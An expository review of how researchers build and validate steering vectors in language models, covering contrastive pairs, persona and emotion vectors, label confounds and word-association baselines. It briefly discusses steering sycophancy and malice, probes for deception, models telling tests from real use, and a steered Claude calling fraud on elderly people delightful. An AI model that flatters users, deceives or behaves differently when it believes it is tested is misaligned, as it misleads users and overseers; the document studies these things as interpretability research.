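Both measures take little compute, and a researcher can calculate them before steering anything. Low agreement between the differences is a warning sign about the pairs. But good scores on both measures show only that the pairs differ in some consistent way, which may not be the target concept. If every unfair story in a dataset were longer than its fair partner, the differences would agree and the groups would separate well, even if the model represented nothing about fairness.

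Braun and colleagues also built vectors from the same questions in seven formats. Some formats followed CAA and added the answer letter. Others left out the answer and put instructions or five examples before the question, encouraging the behaviour in one text and discouraging it in the other. For these, the researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. Some formats combined both methods.

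All seven formats had similar average effects, but their vectors differed, with cosine similarities between formats ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because vectors built in the same format from different samples of 200 to 500 questions had similarities above 0.99. Two almost perpendicular vectors can both make a model more sycophantic, so a successful steering experiment doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's only direction for sycophancy.

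In the thesis that extends this work, Braun suggests that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction fits how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that what researchers treat as one behaviour may be several separate behaviours in the model. For example, flattering someone's poem and agreeing with their politics might lie in different directions, and then the average would fit neither well.

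### Giving the letters new meanings

If a steering vector represents a concept, it should still favour that concept when the answer letters change meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector towards "expected" could represent either the judgment or the letter C. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant in the test questions.

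The table shows how far the vectors moved the models towards the original letter and towards the original meaning. Each number is the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, averaged over four models and adjusted for the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Towards the original letter | Towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
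| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

When the lettering changes, the vectors' effect mostly follows the letters, although with the original lettering the vectors appear to control the model's judgment of social norms. When A, B and C were replaced with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, the effect carried over to the corresponding label, so a vector towards C favoured Z and 3. The component that most directly changes the model's preference between letters made up 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of the effect on the letters. The rest of the vector could still represent social norms.

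On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people have judged good, acceptable or bad, the vectors instead followed the meaning more than the letter. But Gao and colleagues steered in the middle layers for Social Chemistry and about three quarters of the way through the model for NormBank. On NormBank, the preference for letters appeared mainly in later layers. The choice of layer may therefore explain some or all of the difference, so the results don't establish that models represent moral judgments more robustly than social norms.

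These results count only partly against CAA as Panickssery and colleagues used it. They steered the smaller Llama 2 at layer 13 of 32, well before the late layers where the letters dominated, and their target answers were sometimes A and sometimes B. But the experiment shows that a vector can do well on the usual multiple-choice test without controlling the intended judgment.

### From letters to free text

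Free-text answers offer another check because they contain no option letters. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the smaller model's answers showed each behaviour. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the average rating from 0.58 to 1.26, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 0.26. At the same strength, the refusal vector hardly changed the ratings, although it worked on multiple-choice questions.

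In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a similar gap in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. On new multiple-choice questions, the vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average. To check that this shift depended on the behaviour, Raj also built vectors after swapping the two sides of each pair with a probability of one half, so that both sides mixed target and opposite answers. These vectors had an effect close to zero.

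A language model then rated free-text answers from 0 to 4, without knowing which vector had produced them.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Raj didn't check the ratings against human judgments, and each behaviour had only 24 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector raised the rating, which looks more like general disruption than control of the behaviour.

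Reversing pairs at random is a useful control because it shows that the vector depends on some consistent difference between the options, but it can't show whether that difference is the concept or a confound. If the sycophantic options were usually more emphatic, random reversal would cancel the emphasis along with the sycophancy.

### Opposite instructions and whole responses

Researchers can also build vectors from free text. A common recipe produces persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice or humour. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the version by Runjin Chen and colleagues, which uses system prompts, the instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. Five system prompts describe the trait and tell the model to show it, and five matching ones tell the model to suppress it. The model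 answers 20 questions under each prompt, giving 200 responses. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each response, then subtract the average for responses under the suppressing prompts from the average for those under the encouraging prompts.

These pairs include responses that exhibit the trait, but the two sides of each pair match far less closely than in CAA. The two responses to a question may differ in length, vocabulary, tone and factual content. The instructions also differ, and the model can use them at every token of its response, so the vector may partly represent having received a certain kind of instruction.

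Models also don't always follow instructions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) use a second model to score each response for the trait and for coherence. They discard responses that score too low, because a harmless answer on the "evil" side would weaken the contrast. A possible drawback is that obvious displays of the trait are more likely to pass this filter than subtle ones.

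Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they replaced the system prompts with descriptions of a character called Alex. They also tried dialogue and narration. For malice, the vector from each format worked on text in all three, although the dialogue vector's effect on narration was not statistically significant. The narration vector raised the malice score in dialogue by 25.5 points out of 100, more than the dialogue vector did (18.8 points). This transfer suggests that the vectors share something beyond the features of one format.

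But the examples didn't cover every kind of malice. The researchers sorted the malicious texts into the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four types: harm as a means to an end, harm out of wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout training, which the researchers attribute partly to their prompts. We can therefore learn little about harm done in the name of an ideal from an "evil" vector built on these texts. Joshi and He found the same weakness in edited texts that changed only part of a concept.

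Persona vectors may also capture style as much as character. In each of two models, Izawa and colleagues traced the vectors' effect to three attention heads in a single layer. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. The same heads mattered for all six traits they studied, including malice, humour and sycophancy. Steering only these heads strengthened the traits and kept the text more coherent than ordinary steering did. The heads mainly changed style and had little effect on factual content or on following instructions. A researcher who built a persona vector for dishonesty would therefore need to check whether it makes the model state falsehoods or only sound dishonest.

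Other methods try to control free text more tightly. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, and matches the sentences in each pair for length, topic and grammatical structure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the model respond to the same user under an aligned and a malicious system prompt. It then trains a classifier to tell the averaged activations apart and uses the classifier's weights as the direction.

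Averaging activations over a response mixes the trait with the particular words in the response. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tries to separate them by pairing each token's activation on one side of the contrast with the most similar activation on the other, then subtracting. For example, if both activations come from the word "money", subtracting should largely cancel the word and leave the difference in context. Because this method selects for similarity, it may favour pairs in which the trait barely differs.

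| Source of the pairs | What differs besides the trait | Where researchers read the activation |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | The letter, and anything else that distinguishes the two options | At the answer letter |
| Matched sentences, as in *Persona Non Grata* | The words that express the trait, and anything the matching missed | At the last token |
| Opposite system prompts, as in persona vectors | The instructions, and the wording, content and length of the responses | Averaged over the response |
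| Responses matched token by token, as in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* | The content of the responses, with less influence from individual words | At each token and its closest match |

Even "the last token" can be the wrong place to read an activation. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied whether models represent the difference between a test and real use. A fixed position often fell on padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, or on the end-of-text marker. The researchers switched to the closing parenthesis after the answer letter, where the model has already processed the answer. A wrong position raises no error message, because every position yields a vector of the right size, so researchers need to print the token at the chosen position for a sample of texts.

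### When all the successes have one label

Some researchers build steering vectors from a model's own right and wrong answers, hoping to capture the reasoning that leads to the right ones. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows how such a vector can instead capture a preference for one label.

Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, was tested on simple inferences about relations. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on nearly all the entailments and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions.

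The researchers took the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. But all the right answers were on entailments and all the wrong ones on contradictions, so the vector also separated the two labels. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. When they used the vector only on contradictions, accuracy rose from 0 to 100 percent. (Their formula points towards "entailment", but the reported results require a push towards "contradiction".)

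The cross-rule transfer test applies the vector to rules the model already handles correctly. A vector that improves reasoning should do little harm there, but one that only pushes the model towards a particular label should cause errors with that label. On 500 entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, and in all 298 errors the model labelled an entailment as a contradiction. A vector from MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, reduced accuracy to 35.4 percent on questions the model had handled well.

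The drop alone doesn't rule out some improvement in reasoning, because a model that had become better at detecting contradictions might also report too many. Two further tests are harder to explain that way. In the first, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only during the reasoning corrected none of the contradictions, while adding it only at the label corrected them all. In the second, adding a constant to the logit of the preferred label, without changing the activations, gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tasks.

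For another control, Yuan and Vlachos built a vector after randomly shuffling which answers counted as right and wrong, and it also turned every answer into "contradiction". They attribute this to the link between success and label, but shuffling should break that link. The cause may instead be their rescaling of every vector to the same length. Shuffling leaves only a small chance difference between the groups, and if this lies mostly along the label direction, rescaling makes it large enough to strongly affect the label. In Raj's experiment, by contrast, the vectors from randomly reversed pairs had almost no effect.

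The same confound could affect a study of fairness. Suppose a model labels every decision fair. Its answers will be right for the fair decisions and wrong for the unfair ones, so a vector built by contrasting its right and wrong answers may represent little more than the label "unfair". The cross-rule transfer test would apply the vector to decisions that the model correctly labels fair, and count how many the model then labels unfair.

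Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels among the right and wrong answers. This works if the model gets some examples of each label right and some wrong. It is impossible if the model labels every decision fair, because then it labels no unfair decisions correctly. In that case the researcher has to build the vector from texts that differ in fairness, regardless of the model's answers.

### Choosing better source data

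*AutoLexSteer* treats building contrasts as a central problem in steering. Its method builds them automatically for steering from one word to another, such as from "treasury" to "bank", but contrasts for abstract behaviours are harder to automate.

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, propose taking the examples from the data that taught the model the behaviour. They studied refusal in Tülu 3 8B, whose training data is public. They built one vector from each of three safety datasets used to train the model and one from each of four other datasets. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which it reversed the model's behaviour at some strength, making it answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

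The vectors from Tülu's own training data scored between 0.924 and 0.990, and the others between 0.730 and 0.977. To see whether the training mattered, the researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which, as far as anyone knows, was not trained on any of the seven datasets. The datasets from Tülu's training still scored higher on average, by 0.090 on Llama and 0.066 on Tülu. Since the advantage was larger on Llama, it can't come mainly from having trained on the data.

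Most of the difference comes from one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer, which scored 0.730. Without it, the average advantage on Tülu falls from 0.066 to 0.012. The closest comparison is between two parts of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should decline. The part used in Tülu's training scored 0.924, and the part left out scored 0.928. The source of the examples clearly matters for refusal, but what makes them useful seems to be something in their content or style.

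Contrast pairs could plausibly capture style. Bodin and colleagues also scored how closely each dataset resembled the models' own output, and the refusal examples from CAA ranked near the bottom. Those examples were meant to create a clear contrast, and some of the compliant answers sound like a human rather than an AI assistant. This needn't create a confound if both sides of a pair sound equally unnatural, but if only one side does, the vector will partly represent the difference between an assistant's voice and someone else's.

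## Can a text evoke a concept without naming it?

A steering vector can end up capturing answer letters, labels or instructions instead of the concept. The story about Mara and the diary contains none of these, nor the word "guilt". To produce such texts without writing each one by hand, researchers can have a language model write stories about a feeling it must not name, change a single number in a fixed sentence, or list clues to an unspoken word. But a text without the word "guilt" may still contain words that often accompany it, such as "confess" and "blame", so researchers have to find out how much of any result those words explain.

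### Stories that never name the emotion

In the largest study of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write the stories, giving it a topic and an emotion each time and telling it never to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. With 100 topics and 12 stories for each pairing of topic and emotion, the full design has 205,200 stories. In one story for "guilty", a man who once falsified a safety inspection hands over the building and its files to an honest colleague, and his hand shakes as he turns a page.

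The researchers then ran Claude on the stories and averaged its activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Writing $\bar{h}_e$ for the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{h}_{e'}.$$

They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

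Each vector therefore contrasts one emotion with the average of all of them, rather than with an opposite. Every topic is crossed with every emotion, so differences between topics cancel. But the vector still captures anything else Claude tends to write for one emotion and not for others. In the sample stories for "guilty", the characters have pawned a grandmother's ring, covered up an accident, avoided a patient landlord and neglected a dead friend's tree. A vector built from stories like these may represent wrongdoing as well as the feeling of guilt. That is acceptable when studying guilt's natural effect, but not when studying its isolated effect.

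Several checks suggest that the vectors represent more than the details of the stories. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions and confirmed that the stories conveyed the intended feeling. They also calculated that the five tokens the "guilty" vector makes most likely are "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed", although Claude had been told not to use the word or its synonyms in the stories. When they asked Claude "What just happened?" while adding an emotion vector, it replied, as it usually does, that the conversation had only just begun, and didn't describe events from the stories.

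The vectors also responded to new messages that imply an emotion. In one, the user forgot their mother's birthday and she found out they had been at a party. In another, the user lost their dog after fourteen years. Across 12 such messages, the vector for the intended emotion generally matched the activations well. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, probably because Claude was about to reply sympathetically.

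This happened because the researchers read the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. In another test with eight messages, the emotions measured at that colon correlated strongly with those in Claude's reply (0.87) but hardly at all with those at the end of the user's message (0.11). So a researcher who contrasts guilty users with innocent ones and reads the activations at the colon may measure sympathy instead of guilt.

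### From emotions to preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between activities. They presented every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions, and used the choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" had a rating of 2465, formatting tables and spreadsheets had 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people had 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

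The researchers then added a vector to the tokens describing half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead corresponds to winning about 77 percent of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose activation correlated most strongly with the original ratings also tended to change the ratings most when added (r = 0.85).

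These results show that the vectors influence Claude's stated preferences. But how strongly an emotion went with preference depended largely on its valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is (r = 0.76), so the experiment is better evidence for an effect of pleasantness than for one specific to bliss. A study of guilt would need to show that the guilt vector has an effect that vectors for other unpleasant emotions don't.

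Some of the change may also have come from Claude losing track of what the activities were. The researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people while adding the "blissful" vector. At a moderate strength, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the higher strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. But confusion alone wouldn't make one vector raise the ratings and the other lower them.

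### One changed number

Two stories about different emotions share few words, so differences other than the emotion could affect the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also wrote templates in which only a number changes. One is "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

They examined a similar message in more detail. The user feels great after taking Tylenol, is no longer in pain and asks for help getting more of it. The dose is 1000 mg in one version and 8000 mg, a life-threatening amount, in the other. At the digit that differs, the activity of the "terrified" vector does not clearly differ between the versions in the early layers. In later layers the vector is more active for the larger dose, and the difference is greatest at the colon before Claude's reply.

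This is close to a single-token contrast for an abstract concept. No word in either message means "danger". The danger depends on the number together with "took", "mg" and "Tylenol", so the model has to combine them. The messages have the same topic and grammar, and every token keeps its position, so a researcher could also use activation patching. The colon is the same token in both messages, so any difference in activations there must come from the changed digit. The difference in the "terrified" vector's activation also can't come from the user's tone, which is equally cheerful in both.

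The size of the number is still a confound, since the more dangerous dose, 8000 mg, is also the larger number. A second template can rule this out by using a number that means less danger as it gets larger, such as the number of months a family can live on its savings. Another control would keep the digits and replace "mg of Tylenol" with something harmless, such as steps walked.

Changing a word can work similarly, but words often carry their own sentiment, while digits don't. In another experiment, a user says that things with their partner have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers still distinguished the two versions during the party description, so the model had evidently carried the context forward, but "hard" and "good" are already negative and positive words.

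The method works only when changing a quantity changes the concept while the words stay the same. It suits danger, need and greed. It can also make a statement false, as when a seller says a car has done 40,000 miles and the text has already given the true figure as 90,000. But the number alone can't show whether the seller lied or misread the odometer. Guilt also depends on what people knew and intended, and betrayal on whether somebody trusted them. Researchers usually can't express these differences as amounts.

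Even where the method works, it measures the total effect of changing the number. A larger dose also makes harm more likely, a reply more urgent and misuse of the drug more plausible, and the pair can't separate these from fear. Testing a hundred doses in one template doesn't help much, because they all share one scenario. If the activations don't differ, the model may not have learned which doses are safe.

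### Clues to an unspoken word

Guilt and shame are hard to separate by changing one fact, but people can often tell which of the two words a list of clues suggests. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang et al., September 2026) uses such lists as contrast pairs. The model receives a request like "Guess the word from these clues", followed by one of two lists.

| | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| Shared clues | wrongdoing, regret, remorse | wrongdoing, regret, remorse |
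| Distinguishing clues | offense, responsibility, culpable, confess | embarrassment, humiliation, exposed, blush |

The researchers built the steering vector from the activation at the last token of each prompt. The shared clues keep both lists on the same subject. Guilt and shame are also both unpleasant, so this contrast matches valence much more closely than one between guilt and the average of 171 emotions.

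GPT-4o generates 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters remove the poor ones:

1. The lexical filter rejects lists that contain either word, a variant of it or a near-synonym. It also rejects vague clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o answers six yes-or-no questions about each pair, for example whether the shared clues fit both words and whether the lists match in style. It does so three times, and all the answers must be favourable.
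3. A probe on the activations of the model under study must be able to tell the two sides apart, with an AUC of at least 0.70.
4. The last filter merges pairs whose lists for the target word are nearly the same.

About 130 of the 500 pairs survive, roughly a quarter.

Wang and colleagues tested the vectors by having Llama 3.1 8B complete unfinished sentences. For example, Llama completed "After the crowd laughed, she felt sudden public" with "shame in front of everyone". After they added the vector from shame towards guilt, it wrote "guilt over what she had done". GPT-4o scored each completion from 0 (no shift towards the target word's meaning) to 2 (a clear shift).

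| Target word and its partner | Sentences that suggest the target | Sentences that suggest the partner | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, hospital | 1.68 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Negligence, carelessness | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Guilt, shame | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Belief, opinion | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Luck, chance | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity, uncertainty | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
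| Average of 15 pairs | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The middle column is the hardest test because the vector has to overcome the meaning of the sentence. Belief, luck and ambiguity have the lowest scores. The probe in the third filter also generally separated the lists less well for these words, and for "moral" and "guilt", than for concrete words such as "clinic". But negligence, which is also abstract, has the highest score in the middle column. Some scores may also be low because words such as "belief" and "opinion" are so close in meaning that few clues fit only one of them. The scores for abstract words are also less certain because human raters agreed less with GPT-4o about them.

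The third filter mattered most. Without it, the average score on sentences that suggest the target fell from 1.28 to 0.84, while dropping any other filter left it at 1.11 or higher. But using this filter would be circular in a study of how well a model distinguishes guilt from shame, because it keeps only lists that the model can already tell apart.

The clues avoid the word "guilt", but the researchers read the activation just before the model would answer with it. The vector may therefore represent the model's readiness to produce the word more than it represents the concept. The researchers told GPT-4o not to reward the mere appearance of the word, and the completions do fit guilt. But once a model has written "guilt", it will probably continue with something like "over what she had done", so the completions could fit even if the vector only promoted the word. A stricter test would prevent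 the steered model from using the word and check whether its sentences still convey guilt.

The vector also depends on the partner word. Wang and colleagues contrasted guilt separately with shame, regret, blame, offense and culpability, and the vectors had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Averaging the vectors for five partners raised the mean score from 1.28 to 1.46. The averaged vector also had some steering effect on sentences that suggest a partner the researchers hadn't used, such as "remorse". The mean score on these sentences was 0.59, compared with 0.23 on unrelated sentences.

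In a smaller experiment, vectors built from clue lists also steered behaviour. The vector towards honesty and away from sycophancy scored 1.54 on misleading claims from users, compared with 1.24 for a CAA vector. It also caused less unwanted disagreement on ordinary prompts (0.30 against 0.62). But Wang and colleagues had to turn off the check for near-synonyms because it removed useful clues such as "truthful", so the clues for honesty came close to naming it. They call these results preliminary.

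### How much can word associations explain?

Anthropic banned emotion words so that the vectors would represent emotions rather than words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much information vocabulary alone carries, using static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and does not involve running a language model on the story.

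Anthropic hasn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used a collection from an independent replication. For that collection, the open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 12 emotions and the same 100 topics under Anthropic's prompt. The collection began with 1,300 texts, including some neutral dialogues. Filtering removed 493, almost all because they named an emotion despite the ban. The remaining texts included 709 stories.

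Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion much as Anthropic had, and tested it on stories about topics not used to build it. The average AUC, the chance that a story about the target emotion scores higher than one about another emotion, was 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of embeddings. When the method picked one of the 12 emotions for each story, it was right 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for always picking the most common emotion.

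Barenholtz also made directions without using the stories, by taking the vector for one emotion word and subtracting the average of the other eleven. These reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" but still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left, which are words that often occur near it. The result also held outside the model-written stories. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.81 even after Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym.

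A probe can therefore identify an unnamed emotion in a story from word associations alone. Sofroniew and colleagues had already suggested that simple embeddings might show a similar arrangement of emotions. Claude may still rely on more than associations, but Barenholtz reports no language model's score on the same stories, so it is unknown how much better, if at all, a language model would do.

Barenholtz made such a comparison for pain, using sentences from an earlier study, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and controls about fear, sadness and neutral events. Static embeddings separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, while 25 language models had scored 0.91 to 1.00. The gap was clearer when the contrasting sentences described intense positive experiences, which all the language models could separate from pain but static embeddings separated with an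 AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. The choice of contrast therefore determines how much a successful probe can show. If word averages do nearly as well as the model, the texts are a poor test of whether the model represents anything more than those averages capture.

The steering results still hold because they concern behaviour, and Barenholtz explicitly excludes them from the comparison. Adding a vector to Claude's activations changed its choices, and a different classifier's success on a different set of vectors doesn't change that. The Tylenol result also holds because, in an average of static embeddings, the two messages would differ only in the number's vector, which is the same whether the number counts milligrams or steps.

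The baseline is still relevant despite both results, because a vector for cheerful vocabulary might also make an activity more attractive. The evidence that a vector represents an emotion would be stronger if the same vector both responded to a changed fact in otherwise identical text and altered behaviour in the expected way.

Wang and colleagues also tried steering with word vectors. They subtracted the model's input vector for "shame" (the vector before any layer has changed it) from the one for "guilt", and did the same for the other pairs. The resulting vectors scored 0.43 on average, against 1.28 for the clue lists, and made the text much less fluent. This suggests that the clue lists capture something the bare words don't, though the comparison probably favours the clue lists, because the researchers added the input vectors in a middle layer, where the model may represent words quite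 differently.

### Does it matter who writes the stories?

The most faithful replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), applies Anthropic's procedure to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was trained only to predict text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion.

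Both studies looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors vary most. In Claude, the first direction correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and the second with ratings of arousal (0.66), or how intense and activated an emotion is. Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Valence was stable, but arousal appeared as a separate direction only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated.

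Hollowell also repeated the analysis with Gemma's input vectors, averaged over the same stories. The correlation was 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal. Much of the arrangement by valence is therefore already present in the vocabulary, as Barenholtz's results would suggest, while most of the arrangement by arousal seems to arise in the model's layers.

The replication also found that a vector's most active token is a poor guide to what the vector represents, although researchers commonly check vectors by looking at the text that activates them most. Hollowell ran the Gemma vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the most active token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the strongest passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Still, randomly chosen directions peaked on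 such tokens even more often, and the emotion vectors tended to be active across emotional passages.

Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so their agreement could partly reflect how Claude depicts emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design that varied both the model writing the stories and the model processing them. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for every emotion, and each then processed both sets.

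Valence appeared in all four combinations of story writer and tested model, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 at the best layer. The results for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. With Apertus's stories, neither model's correlation exceeded 0.21, but with Gemma's stories they reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so an advantage for a model's own writing can't explain the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, though they haven't checked this. Researchers who use only one writer could therefore mistake a limitation of the stories for a limitation of the model being tested.

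Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues ran steering experiments. *The Geometry of Yes*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, supports the causal findings with evidence from two other models. It found a valence direction in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, and adding vectors for positive emotions made both models more sycophantic, as Anthropic had found in Claude. It also tested whether directions for compliance and seeking approval explained the effect, and concluded that they didn't.

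*Do LLMs “Feel”?* used inputs without emotion words to find the components that produce six basic emotions in Llama 3.2 3B. Adjusting those components made the model express the chosen emotion more than 99 percent of the time, with no instruction about emotion in the prompt. The paper argues that differences in activations must come from the model's emotional mechanism, since the inputs contain no emotion words. Barenholtz's results show why leaving out those words isn't enough. The other words must also be the same for every emotion, or at least carry no information about which one the model should express.

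## How can sentiment, topic and length be kept out of a contrast?

Sentiment, topic and length get into a contrast for different reasons. Sentiment tends to come with the concept, since people disapprove of dishonesty and their writing about it shows this. Topic usually comes from the choice of examples, as when the dishonest texts are court reports and the honest ones are product reviews. Length often comes from the wording, because an honest answer to a hard question may need a caveat that an invented answer doesn't. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, one response in each pair acknowledges that the question is ambiguous and the other picks one interpretation. The two responses may differ a lot in length and wording.

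A vector built from confounded texts can change the confound as well as the concept. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries with vectors from 100 pairs written to differ mainly in one property. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the toxicity vector also made summaries more negative, but the sentiment vector had little effect on toxicity. They explain the asymmetry by saying that negative text isn't necessarily toxic. The sentiment vector's small effect on toxicity is weaker evidence, because safety training suppresses toxicity. Even the toxicity vector typically produced toxic text only at steering strengths above 2.

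### Measuring the imbalance

A researcher can detect a confound by training a classifier that sees only that property and has to guess which side a text comes from. For length, the classifier gets the number of tokens. For topic, it gets a topic label, and for sentiment, a score from an existing sentiment model. It should do no better than chance on new texts. If the confound is either present or absent and the two sides are equally large, the best possible accuracy is

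$$\frac{1 + |\Delta|}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the imbalance from the formula for the difference in means. An accuracy of 80 percent therefore means an imbalance of 0.6.

To estimate how strongly the model responds to a confound, the researcher can build a second vector from texts that differ in the confound but are unrelated to the concept, such as pleasant and unpleasant remarks about the weather. A high cosine similarity between this vector and the concept vector may mean that the confound has influenced the concept vector, although the concept itself may lie partly in that direction.

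Researchers can also test a finished probe on texts that have the confound but lack the concept. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested existing deception probes on honest texts with surface features common in deceptive ones. The probes often gave false alarms, for example on harmless sarcasm.

### Harsh truths and kind lies

Suppose a researcher collects 50 honest and 50 dishonest replies, and 80 percent of the honest replies are pleasant, compared with 20 percent of the dishonest ones. Suppose honesty raises a measurement of the model's activations by 1 and pleasantness raises it by 2.

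| | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 replies, reading 3 | 10 replies, reading 1 | 2.6 |
| Dishonest | 10 replies, reading 2 | 40 replies, reading 0 | 0.4 |

The raw difference is 2.2, of which 1.2 comes from pleasantness. Comparing honest with dishonest replies within each mood gives the true effect of 1 in both cases (3 − 2 and 1 − 0). To correct a steering vector in the same way, the researcher computes the honest-minus-dishonest difference in means separately for pleasant and unpleasant replies, then averages the two.

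This correction loses precision because each comparison includes a group of only ten replies. If the replies are equally noisy, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from 64 replies spread evenly over the four groups. It is better to fill the rare groups. Adding 30 harsh truths and 30 kind lies brings each group to 40 replies, and the raw difference is then 1.

The researcher can also use the same words on both sides:

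| | Dana says, "It's wonderful." | Dana says, "It's awful." |
|---|---|---|
| Dana loved the soup. | Honest | Dishonest |
| Dana hated the soup. | Dishonest | Honest |

Every phrase appears once with honesty and once with dishonesty, so an average of static word embeddings would be identical for the two sides. But each dishonest text combines a positive phrase with a negative one, while the phrases in each honest text agree. A model might respond to that clash rather than to the lie. A useful control is a text that has the clash but no lie, such as one in which Ravi loved the soup and Dana, who hated it, says it's awful.

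The soup texts are a crossed design, but two other methods need fewer texts. Matching gives both texts in a pair the same value of the confound, such as the same topic. Balancing lets the texts in a pair differ but makes the differences cancel out over the whole set. For example, the honest reply can be longer in some pairs and shorter by the same amount in others.

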